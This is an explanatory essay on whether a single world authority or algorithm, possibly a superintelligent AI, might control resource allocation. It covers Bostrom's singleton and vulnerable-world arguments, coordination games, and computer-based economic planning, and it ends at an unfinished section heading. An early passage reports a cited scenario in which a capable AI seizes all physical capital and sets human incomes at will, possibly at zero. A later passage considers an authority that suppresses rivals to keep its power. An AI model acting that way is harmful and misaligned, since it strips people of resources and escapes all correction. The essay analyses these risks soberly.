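# Whether a single authority or algorithm would control who gets resources, and the risk of total control

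## What a singleton is, and the ways of deciding who gets what

Every economy has some way of deciding who gets what. In most countries today, how much housing, food and energy people can buy depends largely on their wages, though taxes and pensions adjust the result and some people live off property. If machines come to do most of the work, wages can no longer determine most of what people get, and resources must be distributed some other way. People could live off capital in a market, everyone could own a share in the machines, or a single authority, human or artificial, could hand out resources by order.

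*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models how AI would affect incomes. In the model, production needs physical capital (machines, including computers and robots) and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. Labour keeps a stable share of income as long as some essential tasks need a human. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share tends to zero and capital's share to one, so a person's income comes to depend on what they own. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), labour's share also falls to zero, but people may go on working, with wages that settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work.

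Growiec and colleagues also describe a case in which a sufficiently capable AI, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals, takes all physical capital and sets human incomes "at its will", potentially at zero. They set this case aside because no redistribution policy would survive it. Such an AI would be an allocator (whoever or whatever decides how to divide scarce resources) accountable to nobody.

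### Bostrom's definition

The usual word for a single supreme authority, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which appeared in a journal in 2006. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over major features of its domain, which Bostrom says include taxation and territorial allocation. The definition therefore includes the power to decide who holds which land and how much of their income people keep.

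Many arrangements would qualify as a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone else to thwart. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, those cultures and their values would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. Or a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, holdouts would gain by joining, and the code would become self-enforcing worldwide. A world government would not qualify, however, if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, the criterion is whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

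The term "singleton" covers both a moral code that nobody administers and a dictator who can seize a house. These have little in common, so what is true of one may well not be true of the other.

A singleton also need not plan anything. Bostrom allows that it could contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its aims. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry adds that this variety would exist within strict limits. A machine singleton might only guarantee security and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form some sort of singleton. He thought the main attraction of a singleton was that it could solve global coordination problems, and the main danger was that nothing outside it could check it if it went bad.

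### How many powers, and which mechanism

Discussions of one AI running the world tend to confuse how many supreme powers there are with how resources reach people. A singleton is a single supreme power. The alternative is a multipolar world, with several independent powers, none able to overrule the rest. A market distributes resources through prices and private ownership. Shared ownership gives members of a community a claim on its land or machines, whatever they can pay. Under command, an authority decides who gets what; if it also directs production, the system is usually called central planning.

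| | One supreme power | Several independent powers |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A singleton that keeps the peace, enforces contracts and leaves prices to buyers and sellers | Rival states whose citizens trade privately owned goods |
| Shared ownership | A world republic that holds the machines for everyone and pays each person an equal dividend | Countries that each run such a fund for their own citizens |
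| Command | A superintelligent machine that assigns homes, energy and computing power worldwide | A national planner among rivals, as in the Soviet Union |

The lower two rows are forms of post-capitalist allocation, meaning that the division of goods does not depend on private ownership of the means of production. Real arrangements mix the rows. Growiec and colleagues cite the market-socialist economy that John Roemer considered in 1994. It has coupons and mutual funds, and combines a broad claim on capital with ordinary buying and selling.

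The two questions are separate, but they affect each other at the extremes. Property under a market-friendly singleton is secure only as long as the singleton respects it, since Bostrom's second power is an ability that a ruler has even without using it. A planner who meant to direct all of the world's resources would need to be strong enough that no state could refuse, so it would have to be a singleton or something close to one.

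### Rule by algorithm, and how far rule reaches

A computer system could make the decisions in either column of the table. An algorithmic authority is a computer system whose outputs are binding decisions about what people may have or do. A program that ranks applicants for public housing is an algorithmic authority if its ranking determines who gets housing, but the ranking is only advice if an official can override it.

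The phrase "algorithmic authority" has had looser meanings. The writer Clay Shirky, in an essay excerpted in P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, used it for people's decision to trust a process such as Google's PageRank, which combines many unvetted sources without a human vouching for the result. Lustig and Nardi (2015), in *Algorithmic Authority*, defined it as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true. In their interviews and surveys, Bitcoin users preferred this kind of authority to conventional institutions, which the users distrusted. Bitcoin is a useful case because its software decides who holds which coins with no supreme power behind it. But Bitcoin users opted in, and a system that allocates housing or electricity might lack that legitimacy because it could bind people who never accepted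 it.

How far rule reaches into people's lives is a separate question. Authoritarian rule mainly suppresses political opposition, while totalitarian rule seeks control over all of life. The political scientist Juan Linz defined the authoritarian type in a 1964 article on Franco's Spain. Linz and Stepan restate the definition in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, where they say that an authoritarian regime tolerates limited political pluralism, has no elaborate guiding ideology and seldom mobilises the population, and that its leaders act within ill-defined but fairly predictable limits. Such a regime often leaves much of independent economic and social life in place. The totalitarian ideal type has eliminated almost all of it. It has a utopian ideology and obligatory mass organisations, and nobody inside or outside the elite can predict what the leadership will do.

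Few countries come close to the totalitarian type. Linz and Stepan took the 125 countries that had not been steady democracies between 1978 and 1987 and counted as totalitarian the nine that had the worst possible scores for political rights and civil liberties in every year. The other 116 were all classed as "authoritarian", so Linz and Stepan wanted more categories.

Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski included the economy in their definition of totalitarianism. *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1969) describes totalitarian dictatorship as, in a sense, autocracy adapted to industrial society. Their 1956 book, as summarised in Brooker's *Non Democratic Regimes*, lists six mutually supporting features: an ideology, a single party, a police force that uses terror, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons and a centrally directed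 economy. The economic feature did not fit fascist regimes well, since they had kept a form of private ownership. Friedrich and Brzezinski acknowledged this variation but still classed Nazi Germany as totalitarian. Totalitarian regimes therefore did not all divide goods in the same way. These regimes had rivals, so they were not singletons, but Hannah Arendt thought they aspired to be. In Brooker's account, she believed totalitarian movements aimed to dominate the whole population of the earth.

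### Why automation does not end scarcity

Automation would not make everything plentiful, so some way of deciding who gets what would still be needed. It lowers the cost of whatever machines can reproduce, which may be most of what people now buy, but it can't create more coastline. Energy supply can grow, but slowly. A 2026 commentary in Fair Observer points out that an American county can receive only a limited amount of firm power before its transmission lines need a decade of upgrades, and that the stock of permitted land near existing lines is fixed. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that human time also stays limited.

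Whether computing power will stay scarce is less settled, and depends on whether people keep finding new uses for it. Growiec and colleagues expect physical hardware, including computers and robots, to become the bottleneck on growth once human thinking no longer is. Somebody would then have to choose how to use the hardware. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that fusion energy or defence against asteroids would be a better use than replacing every remaining human job. Current prices also suggest that computing power is scarce. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years before, although better chips had since arrived. Trammell pointed out that in the past the value of a unit of computation had halved every 18 months or so, as people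 ran out of valuable uses for it.

Positional goods are inherently scarce, because people value them because others lack them. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes experiments in which he and Kristof Madarasz told some subjects that a random subset of people would be unable to get a product. Those subjects were willing to pay roughly twice as much, even though the product was identical and they were anonymous, so they had no one to show off to. Producing more cannot satisfy the desire for such goods, because a good that everyone can have loses what made it desirable.

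Does cheap production at least make the remaining scarce things cheaper? Not in general. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else, and gets this relation:

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

The left side is the total rent on the fixed good, its price p times its quantity S. M is the economy's total resources, and qX is what people spend on the automated good, its price times the quantity they buy. The weights β and γ measure how much people care about the fixed good and about everything else. If automation cuts the price q and people buy only a little more, qX falls, and people spend part of what they save on the same land, which pushes up the rent. If they buy so much more that qX rises, the rent falls. The preprint is theory only, and its author used AI tools extensively in deriving and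 drafting it, but this result is easy to check by hand because people in the model split whatever they don't spend on the automated good between the fixed good and everything else in the ratio β to γ.

### One flat by the sea

Four households would like to use a seafront flat, which is available 52 weeks a year. After paying for machine-made goods, household A has 40 units of income left and B, C and D have 20 each, so the four have 100 in total. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each household spends half of its means on weeks at the flat, though this share is unrealistically high. The weights in Song's formula are then equal, and the flat's yearly rent comes to 100.

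Suppose A owns the flat and sells the weeks privately. A's means are 40 plus the 100 in rent. A spends half of that, 70, on weeks and gets 70 per cent of the year, about 36 weeks, in effect paying itself for them. The others spend 10 each and get about five weeks apiece. Nobody ordered this result, and B can have more weeks by giving up something else. But 50 of A's 70 percentage points come from the rent on the flat, and 20 come from A's other income of 40.

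If the four own the flat jointly, still sell the weeks at the market price and split the rent equally, each receives 25. A now has 65 to B's 45, and takes about 17 weeks against just under 12 for each of the others. This arrangement lasts only if each household keeps its share. Growiec and colleagues make the same point about universal basic capital, their term for giving everyone a right to part of the income from capital. They argue that the policy would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate the holdings. If B, C and D could sell their quarters to A, the first arrangement could soon return. The owners could also stop using money and give each household equal points that can be used only for weeks in this flat, so that each gets 13 weeks. Song objects that points block trades that would suit both sides, such as D swapping weeks for a boat.

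An allocator's order could produce any of these divisions, or none of them. It might give all 52 weeks to C, whose daughter has bad lungs, which the market would do only if somebody paid for it. The result depends on the allocator's goal and knowledge. If the goal is the greatest total satisfaction, then in Song's model the weeks should go to households in proportion to how strongly each wants time by the sea, and the allocator has to learn this from people who have good reason to exaggerate. It could just as well favour the household that causes it the least trouble. In a multipolar world, a family that thinks the order unjust might move to a coast under another power, but under a singleton that allocates by command, the same authority assigns the flats on every coast.

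## The case for a single authority

The case for a single supreme authority starts from problems that a market or a jointly owned fund cannot solve. Either can divide what a community has, but neither can stop a neighbouring power from building missiles. Bostrom argues that some of these problems may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers, because each power does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

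### Ten powers and a costly restraint

Suppose ten powers can each give up some dangerous activity, such as testing a new weapon. A power that gives it up loses 3 points, but every power, itself included, gains 1. A power that holds back alone therefore ends up 2 points worse off. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 points and loses 3, which leaves it 7 better off. But a power that carries on while the other nine hold back gains 9. Whatever the others do, each power does 2 points better by carrying on, and if all ten reason this way, they all end up with zero.

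If a penalty means that a power loses more than 2 by carrying on, whether in fines, lost trade or anything else it cares about, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the others do. All ten powers should want the penalty, even though it threatens them, because it raises each one's payoff from 0 to 7.

### Bostrom's four coordination problems

Arms races fit the example closely. Bostrom notes that they are expensive even when no war follows. His main case in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is the Cold War. He points out that both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and that getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced it and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Independent states did have some success, though. Only nine have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom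 partly credits to treaties and nonproliferation efforts.

His second problem is a race to colonise space, which he fears would "burn up our cosmic commons". The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonies also want different things and are free to pursue them. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

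The number of new colonies that each colony founds is roughly

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has for launching seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the front, G has to equal 1. Suppose ten of a colony's seeds survived. Its members could have left sooner, with fewer seeds, and still replaced themselves, and those who did so would have pulled ahead. The race therefore uses up any surplus, until on average only one seed survives out of all those a colony launches.

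Hanson's model gives Bostrom less support than the phrase about burning suggests. Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and he compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model predicts vast unused resources behind the front, wherever exploiting them would take too long. It also depends on many rounds of selection. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, notes that Hanson's model differs from its own in this respect, because his colonists travel short distances and so pass through many generations.

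Colonists who could send probes straight to distant galaxies would go through fewer generations, and selection for speed would have less time to work.

A supreme authority on Earth would also need control before the first ships left, and some way of keeping the descendants of their crews loyal. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

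The third problem is extreme inequality after one side's breakthrough. Bostrom worries that a state, an elite group or even one person could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. Suppose the ten powers are racing for a breakthrough worth 100, and the winner keeps it all. With equal chances, each gets 10 on average, but nine will get nothing. An agreement to share equally would guarantee each of them 10, so they have good reason to sign before anyone pulls ahead. After the breakthrough, the winner would want to break the agreement, and only a stronger enforcer could prevent that.

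Bostrom acknowledges that the winner might itself become a singleton, but argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equitably. That depends on who creates it. If a few states set one up for their own benefit, they would bring about the same inequality sooner.

### Competition that wears values away

Bostrom's fourth problem is harmful evolutionary pressure. He sees no firm reason to expect evolution always to lead to desirable results, and thinks a singleton could deliberately change which traits help people or other agents survive and multiply. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a broader version of this argument in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". When people compete for one thing, some can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. The rest must then do the same or lose out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before,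 but without the thing they sacrificed. Alexander's preferred solution is a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

Working hours may be an everyday example. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) starts from John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour week. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, yet people typically work between 1,350 and more than 2,200 hours a year, compared with the 780 that Keynes's prediction implies. Dasdan argues that each firm does better by expanding output than by cutting hours, even though firms would all be better off if they all showed restraint.

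This preliminary working paper, which Dasdan wrote with AI assistance, also contains evidence against such a bleak view. Annual working hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, although the decline has largely stalled since the 1970s. Dasdan cites research that attributes most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. National governments could therefore change the outcome without a world authority, though Dasdan considers their success partial and costly.

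*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and suggests 95 per cent selfish instead. Whether that makes restraint worthwhile depends on how many others benefit. If each of the ten powers values a gain to another power at a twentieth of a gain to itself, restraint brings it an extra 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which does not make up for its loss of 2. With the same losses and gains, restraint would be worthwhile only if there were more than 41 powers.

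### The vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more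 than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and a supreme authority would help with some more than others.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | What a supreme authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery | Make every state watch its people closely enough to stop an attack in preparation |
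| A few powers gain by striking first | Missile submarines become easy to track, so no side can count on being able to retaliate | Order states to dismantle the weapons, and send inspectors |
| Many people each do a little harm | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Compel every state to cut emissions |
| Everyone misjudges a technology | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Help only if it is more cautious than the powers it replaces |

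Preventing some of these disasters would mean deciding who may have certain goods. If a battery could set off a nuclear bomb, governments would have to confiscate batteries. Bostrom also suggests a milder measure, in which a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service so that individuals would not own the machines.

He also argues against waiting for a clear threat, because states can take decades to negotiate an agreement and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers of doing so, such as helping despots stay in power.

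Bostrom's argument also supports a narrower authority than a singleton that allocates everything. He says global institutions would need to prevent wars between great powers and manage the most dangerous technologies, but would not need to make states cooperate on many other issues. A body with these powers could leave housing and food to markets or national governments.

### Whether the enforcer must be supreme

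In the example of the ten powers, an enforcer only has to be able to take more than 2 from a violator. The other nine powers could do this by each withdrawing trade worth 0.25 to the violator, for a total of 2.25. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 4. Violating is also less attractive if the powers face the same choice every year and one violation ends everyone's restraint for good, because the violator gets 9 instead of 7 in the first year and then loses 7 in every later year.

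A monitored treaty could therefore work without any supreme power. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources such as pastures and irrigation systems, sometimes through several layers of organisation with no single manager. As Dasdan summarises her 1990 findings, communities can succeed if groups are small, boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another, and penalties increase with the seriousness of the offence. Many shared resources lack these conditions. Ostrom's communities also usually had a state above them, which sovereign powers do not.

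Repeated dealings also work only under certain conditions. Dasdan notes that the standard result assumes patient players, a game without a final round and actions that everyone can observe. A successful enough violation would end the game. If breaking the treaty brought one power 50 and left the others unable to retaliate, that power would have no reason to fear a later penalty. The enforcer would have to stop the violation before it succeeded, which might require more force than any single power had. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to rebuild one. If no one else had nuclear weapons, that institution would be close to supreme, even if its charter covered only nuclear weapons.

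### An authority over AI chips

Some proposals would give an international body authority over a single resource, the chips that train and run AI systems. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to declare it and accept monitoring. They could still use existing AI systems, and inspections would check that they used their chips only for permitted purposes.

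Such a body would not decide who gets a flat or a meal, but its authority could still affect much of the economy if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, computers and other hardware become the bottleneck on growth. Companies or countries might then need its permission to use a large cluster before they could expand production.

Dasdan thinks AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, entry is cheap and violations are hard to verify. He cites as evidence the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war have much less reason to show restraint than countries negotiating in peacetime. Violations are also harder to verify for software than for large clusters of chips, which inspectors can count.

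### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is a prediction that a singleton will eventually form, whether or not the result would be good. He thinks this is probable partly because people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it leads to a single world order. He also expects some technologies to help, such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, though widespread cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to form. Support might grow as global problems became more obvious, especially after a disaster, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

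The historical trend toward larger political units is weak evidence for the last step, a union of the whole world. Bands and city-states often merged because they faced rivals, or because a rival conquered them. A world union would have no outside rival to encourage it. The trend has also not run in one direction. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. The League of Nations and the United Nations never gained the power to tax people or to overrule the strongest states.

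The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it may sound. It has no deadline, and because a singleton can exist without a ruler, the hypothesis could turn out true without anyone gaining the power to assign homes or energy.

### Having no rival to learn from

The main objection to a single authority is that nothing outside it could correct its mistakes. Suppose every government has a one in ten chance of turning bad. On average, one of ten equally sized states will turn bad, while a single world government has a one in ten chance of turning bad for everybody. The expected number of people under bad rule is the same at first, but with ten states, the bad one has neighbours that could help correct it.

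Bostrom describes several ways in which neighbouring states can protect people from a bad government. They may overtake a state with a ruinous economic system, or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technologies may eventually reach those who stay. A more successful society can also inspire reform or revolution. East Germans, for example, could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and many left. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. Bostrom's 2019 paper says that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

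He replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy, since a superintelligent one might increase diversity if this served its goals.

This reply is strongest when the worry is that the authority will make honest mistakes. A well-meaning authority could let one province use markets and another use central planning, watch the results and let people move between them. The reply is much weaker if the authority wants to keep its power or has bad aims, because the provinces would be independent only as long as the authority allowed. It could shut down a province that became an attractive example to the others.

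## The case for planning by computer

Central planning is a much bigger job than banning weapons or inspecting chips, which a world authority could do while leaving bread and clothing to the market. For every product, a central planner has to decide how much to make, by which method and from which materials, and each decision changes what is left for other products. Defenders of computer planning argue that this is mostly calculation. If so, a planner with enough computing power could match a market, and might beat it where market prices leave out something important, such as pollution.

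### Lange's trial and error

The argument grew out of a dispute among economists in the 1920s and 1930s. Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners could not compare costs without market prices for machines and materials. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins thought planners could find the right prices in theory, by solving a huge set of equations, but never in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error, without solving the equations.

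In Lange's system, people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like, while a Central Planning Board sets the prices of what factories use. As Wang and Li (2017) explain in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, every manager must use only the board's prices in the accounts. Suppose the board prices steel at 10, and factories ask for 120 tonnes when only 100 exist. The board raises the price to 11, and requests fall to 108. At 12 they fall to 100, so the board keeps that price. The board sets prices by watching shortages and surpluses, so it doesn't have to ask why any factory wants steel.

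Lange thought this system could do better than real capitalism, and *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) summarises his reasons. Society would control how income is distributed, planners could count costs that private firms ignore (though Lange did not say exactly how), and monopolies already distort prices in real markets. He also expected a rich society to give away more and more necessities, because people stop wanting more of some goods even when the price is close to zero.

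In his last essay on the subject, published in 1967 after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the reply much simpler, because planners could put the equations into a machine and get the answer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", but he did not want to abolish it. He thought some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and socialist countries already sold consumer goods through shops. He considered computers especially useful for planning long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions and a large investment changes those conditions. For example, few people want a television set until somebody has built a television industry.

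Cottrell and Cockshott support planning but criticize both versions of Lange's idea. If the board takes months to find the right prices, factories must use the wrong ones in the meantime. Some will not get the steel they asked for, and their customers will go short of parts. In a market, the steel goes to whoever pays most, but it is unclear who would get it under Lange's board. If a computer simulates the trial and error instead, it needs information in advance about how much people would buy at prices they have never faced.

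### Ten million products in 17 minutes

Cottrell and Cockshott propose that a computer make sure the production plan is consistent, while shoppers show what they want through what they buy.

The planners would measure a product's cost by the hours of labour that go into it, including the labour behind its materials. For product i,

vᵢ = hᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

where v is a product's labour value, h is the hours of direct work on one unit, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of product j that goes into one unit of product i. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 8 hours of direct work and half a tonne of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 2 hours and a fifth of a tonne of steel. Each value depends on the other. A computer can start with the direct hours, 8 and 2, and put them into the formula to get 9 and 3.6. Another round gives 9.8 and 3.8, and the figures eventually settle at 10 hours for steel and 4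 for coal. The same kind of calculation shows how much steel and coal the economy must make in total to deliver a given list of final goods.

A real economy has many more products. Cottrell and Cockshott use an estimate of 10 million for the Soviet Union and assume a mid-1980s supercomputer that could carry out 200 million instructions a second.

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | About 1.5 million years |
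| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds, as in the steel and coal example | About 3 years |
| Do the same, but skip every input that a product does not use, leaving about 100 inputs per product | About 17 minutes |

At 100 billion instructions a second, the last calculation would take two seconds.

This is a good answer to the objection that there are too many equations, but the computer starts with a fixed list of final goods and one fixed recipe for each product. It does not choose between recipes or work out whether people would be better off with more bread and less cloth. Somebody also has to collect the recipes and keep them up to date. Cottrell and Cockshott argue elsewhere that a network of cheap personal computers, one or more in each enterprise, could do this.

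Shoppers then correct the list of final goods. Workers get certificates for the hours they have worked, minus tax, and can spend them only on consumer goods. Suppose a coat takes 10 hours of labour to make, but so many people want one that the shops have to charge 12 to avoid running out. Because people will give up more hours for the coat than it takes to make, the next plan includes more coats. If a radio that takes 10 hours to make sells only at 8, the next plan includes fewer radios. A new product counts as a success if it sells for at least as many hours as it takes to make. To find such products, society would set aside part of its labour time as an innovation budget. At least two agencies might share it out, so that inventors have more than one chance of support.

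Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, complain that such models focus on computing power and include little about incentives or innovation. The innovation budget partly answers the complaint about innovation. On incentives, Cottrell and Cockshott expect experts to gain prestige for good investment decisions and lose influence for bad ones. They deny that anyone needs the prospect of a fortune to decide well, but offer no evidence that prestige would be enough.

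If machines did all the work, the scheme would have a more basic problem. No product would need direct labour, so every labour value would be zero and nobody would earn certificates. The planner would have to measure costs by whatever was still scarce.

### Kantorovich's shadow prices

In 1939, the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable plan that a fixed supply of inputs allows. It works provided that doubling the output of any process requires doubling its inputs. Kantorovich won a Nobel Prize in economics in 1975.

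Suppose an automated economy makes only bread and cloth, from energy and machine-hours.

| | Energy | Machine-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of bread | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One unit of cloth | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total available | 100 | 80 | |

The planner also needs an objective function, the quantity the system is set to maximise. In this example, it is 3 times the number of units of bread plus 4 times the number of units of cloth.

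If the planner makes only bread, the machine-hours run out after 40 units. These are worth 120, and 60 units of energy go unused. If it makes only cloth, the energy runs out after 50 units, which are worth 200, and 30 machine-hours go unused. The best plan uses up both inputs:

bread + 2 × cloth = 100

2 × bread + cloth = 80

The solution is 20 units of bread and 40 of cloth, worth 60 + 160 = 220.

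The shadow price of an input is how much one more unit of it would add to the plan's total value. With three more units of energy, the planner could make two more units of cloth and one less of bread. This would add 8 − 3 = 5 to the total, so the shadow price of energy is 5/3. With three more machine-hours, the planner could make two more units of bread and one less of cloth. This would add 6 − 4 = 2, so the shadow price of a machine-hour is 2/3.

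At these prices, the inputs for a unit of bread cost 5/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3, and those for a unit of cloth cost 2 × 5/3 + 2/3 = 4, so both processes break even. This also proves that no better plan exists. Each product is worth exactly as much as its inputs, so no mix of bread and cloth can be worth more than all the available inputs, which are worth 100 × 5/3 + 80 × 2/3 = 220.

Shadow prices also let people make some decisions without seeing the whole plan. Suppose an engineer considers making rope, which is worth 5 and takes 2 units of energy and 3 machine-hours. The inputs cost about 5.33, more than the rope is worth, so the economy should not make it. If rope were worth 6, making it would be profitable, and the planner should recalculate. However, a bakery cannot use the prices to decide how much to make, because it breaks even whether it makes 5 units or 20. It still needs an order from the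 planner or some information about demand.

### A fully automated economy

The example assumes that bread is worth 3 and cloth 4. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, takes such values from what people buy. He imagines an economy in which no human works in production or management. The machines offer their output to consumers at prices where people buy exactly the amount on offer. Goods that production uses up completely, like energy in the example, have no consumer price and add nothing to the objective.

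McAllester counts a plan as optimal if no small change that the available inputs allow would raise the value of output at current prices. He shows that a plan meets this condition exactly when shadow prices exist at which every process in use makes zero profit and no unused process would make a profit. For each process in use,

Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ)(Outᵢ − Inᵢ) = 0

where pᵢ is the consumer price of good i, λᵢ is its shadow price, and Outᵢ and Inᵢ are the amounts that the process makes and uses. Every good has one kind of price or the other, but not both. For bread, the formula gives 3 − 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0.

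Economists also expect zero profit under perfect competition, because a profitable process attracts competitors until the profit disappears. A central planner and profit-seeking agents would therefore leave the same plans unchanged. On this measure, a perfectly competitive market and a planner that has already found the best plan do equally well.

The theorem doesn't show how either of them would reach the optimum. It describes an economy at one moment, with no new technology, and assumes that every process is linear. The optimum is also only "first order", meaning that the condition covers only the immediate effect of small changes. McAllester notes that a plan could satisfy it and still be a local minimum. The planner might also overlook a new consumer product. If engines go only into cars, their consumer price counts as zero, so the condition shows no gain from selling some engines directly,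 even if people would pay for them. In practice, an automated economy would have to improve its plan step by step and keep measuring prices as they changed. McAllester leaves open whether it would keep to its goal while doing so.

McAllester compares buying to voting, and acknowledges two problems with the goal, that rich people get more votes and that poor or ill people may have more urgent needs. He sets fairness aside, but suggests that purchases would be a better guide if everyone had the same basic income.

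The precise wording of the goal matters too. Suppose people would buy 40 loaves at a price of 3, or 30 loaves at a price of 5. Sales would total 120 in the first case and 150 in the second, so a planner programmed to maximise the value of sales would bake less bread, as a monopolist might. McAllester's condition avoids this by valuing each small change at current prices.

### Companies that already plan

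All of these methods need data about what each process uses and what people want. Some defenders of planning point out that large companies already collect such data and plan with it. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski's 2019 book *The People's Republic of Walmart* claims in its subtitle that the world's biggest corporations are laying the foundation for socialism. *Max* (Parson 2020), a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, cites the book on how quickly planning has spread within companies and their supply networks. Amazon, for example, relies heavily on algorithms to run its operations. Parson reasons that companies would not choose central direction over internal markets unless they had the data to do it well.

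This shows that planning can work on a very large scale, but a company has help that a planner for the whole economy would lack. A retailer can look up what trucks and fuel cost, because other firms buy and sell them. If it plans badly, it loses customers to its rivals. Companies also plan for their own profit, as Parson notes, so their systems may not measure what a public planner would care about.

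China has had its own debate about planning with big data. Jack Ma, who founded the e-commerce company Alibaba, predicted in a speech that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades. He compared having so much data to having an X-ray machine and a CT scanner for the world economy. *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* quotes the speech and replies that sales data only record past purchases, and that planners would still lack market prices for calculating costs. The article appeared in Mises Wire, whose publisher promotes Mises's school of economics.

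Wang and Li, two economists in Sichuan, also doubt that data would be enough. They argue that an economy differs from the weather because people make choices and live under particular institutions. Without new institutions, they think, big data would offer only more of what computers offered in Lange's time. They propose a "plan-oriented market economy", in which state-owned enterprises would lead internet platforms in competitive industries. The market would still have the decisive role in allocating resources, while the state would guide industrial development.

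Wang and Li want to keep a market partly because they consider the market economy by far the most innovative system yet, and they fear that a country with slower innovation would lose out in world trade. Their proposal is therefore much less ambitious than replacing the market with a computer. A singleton would have no foreign competitors, so the worry about trade would not apply to it.

### Parson's three designs

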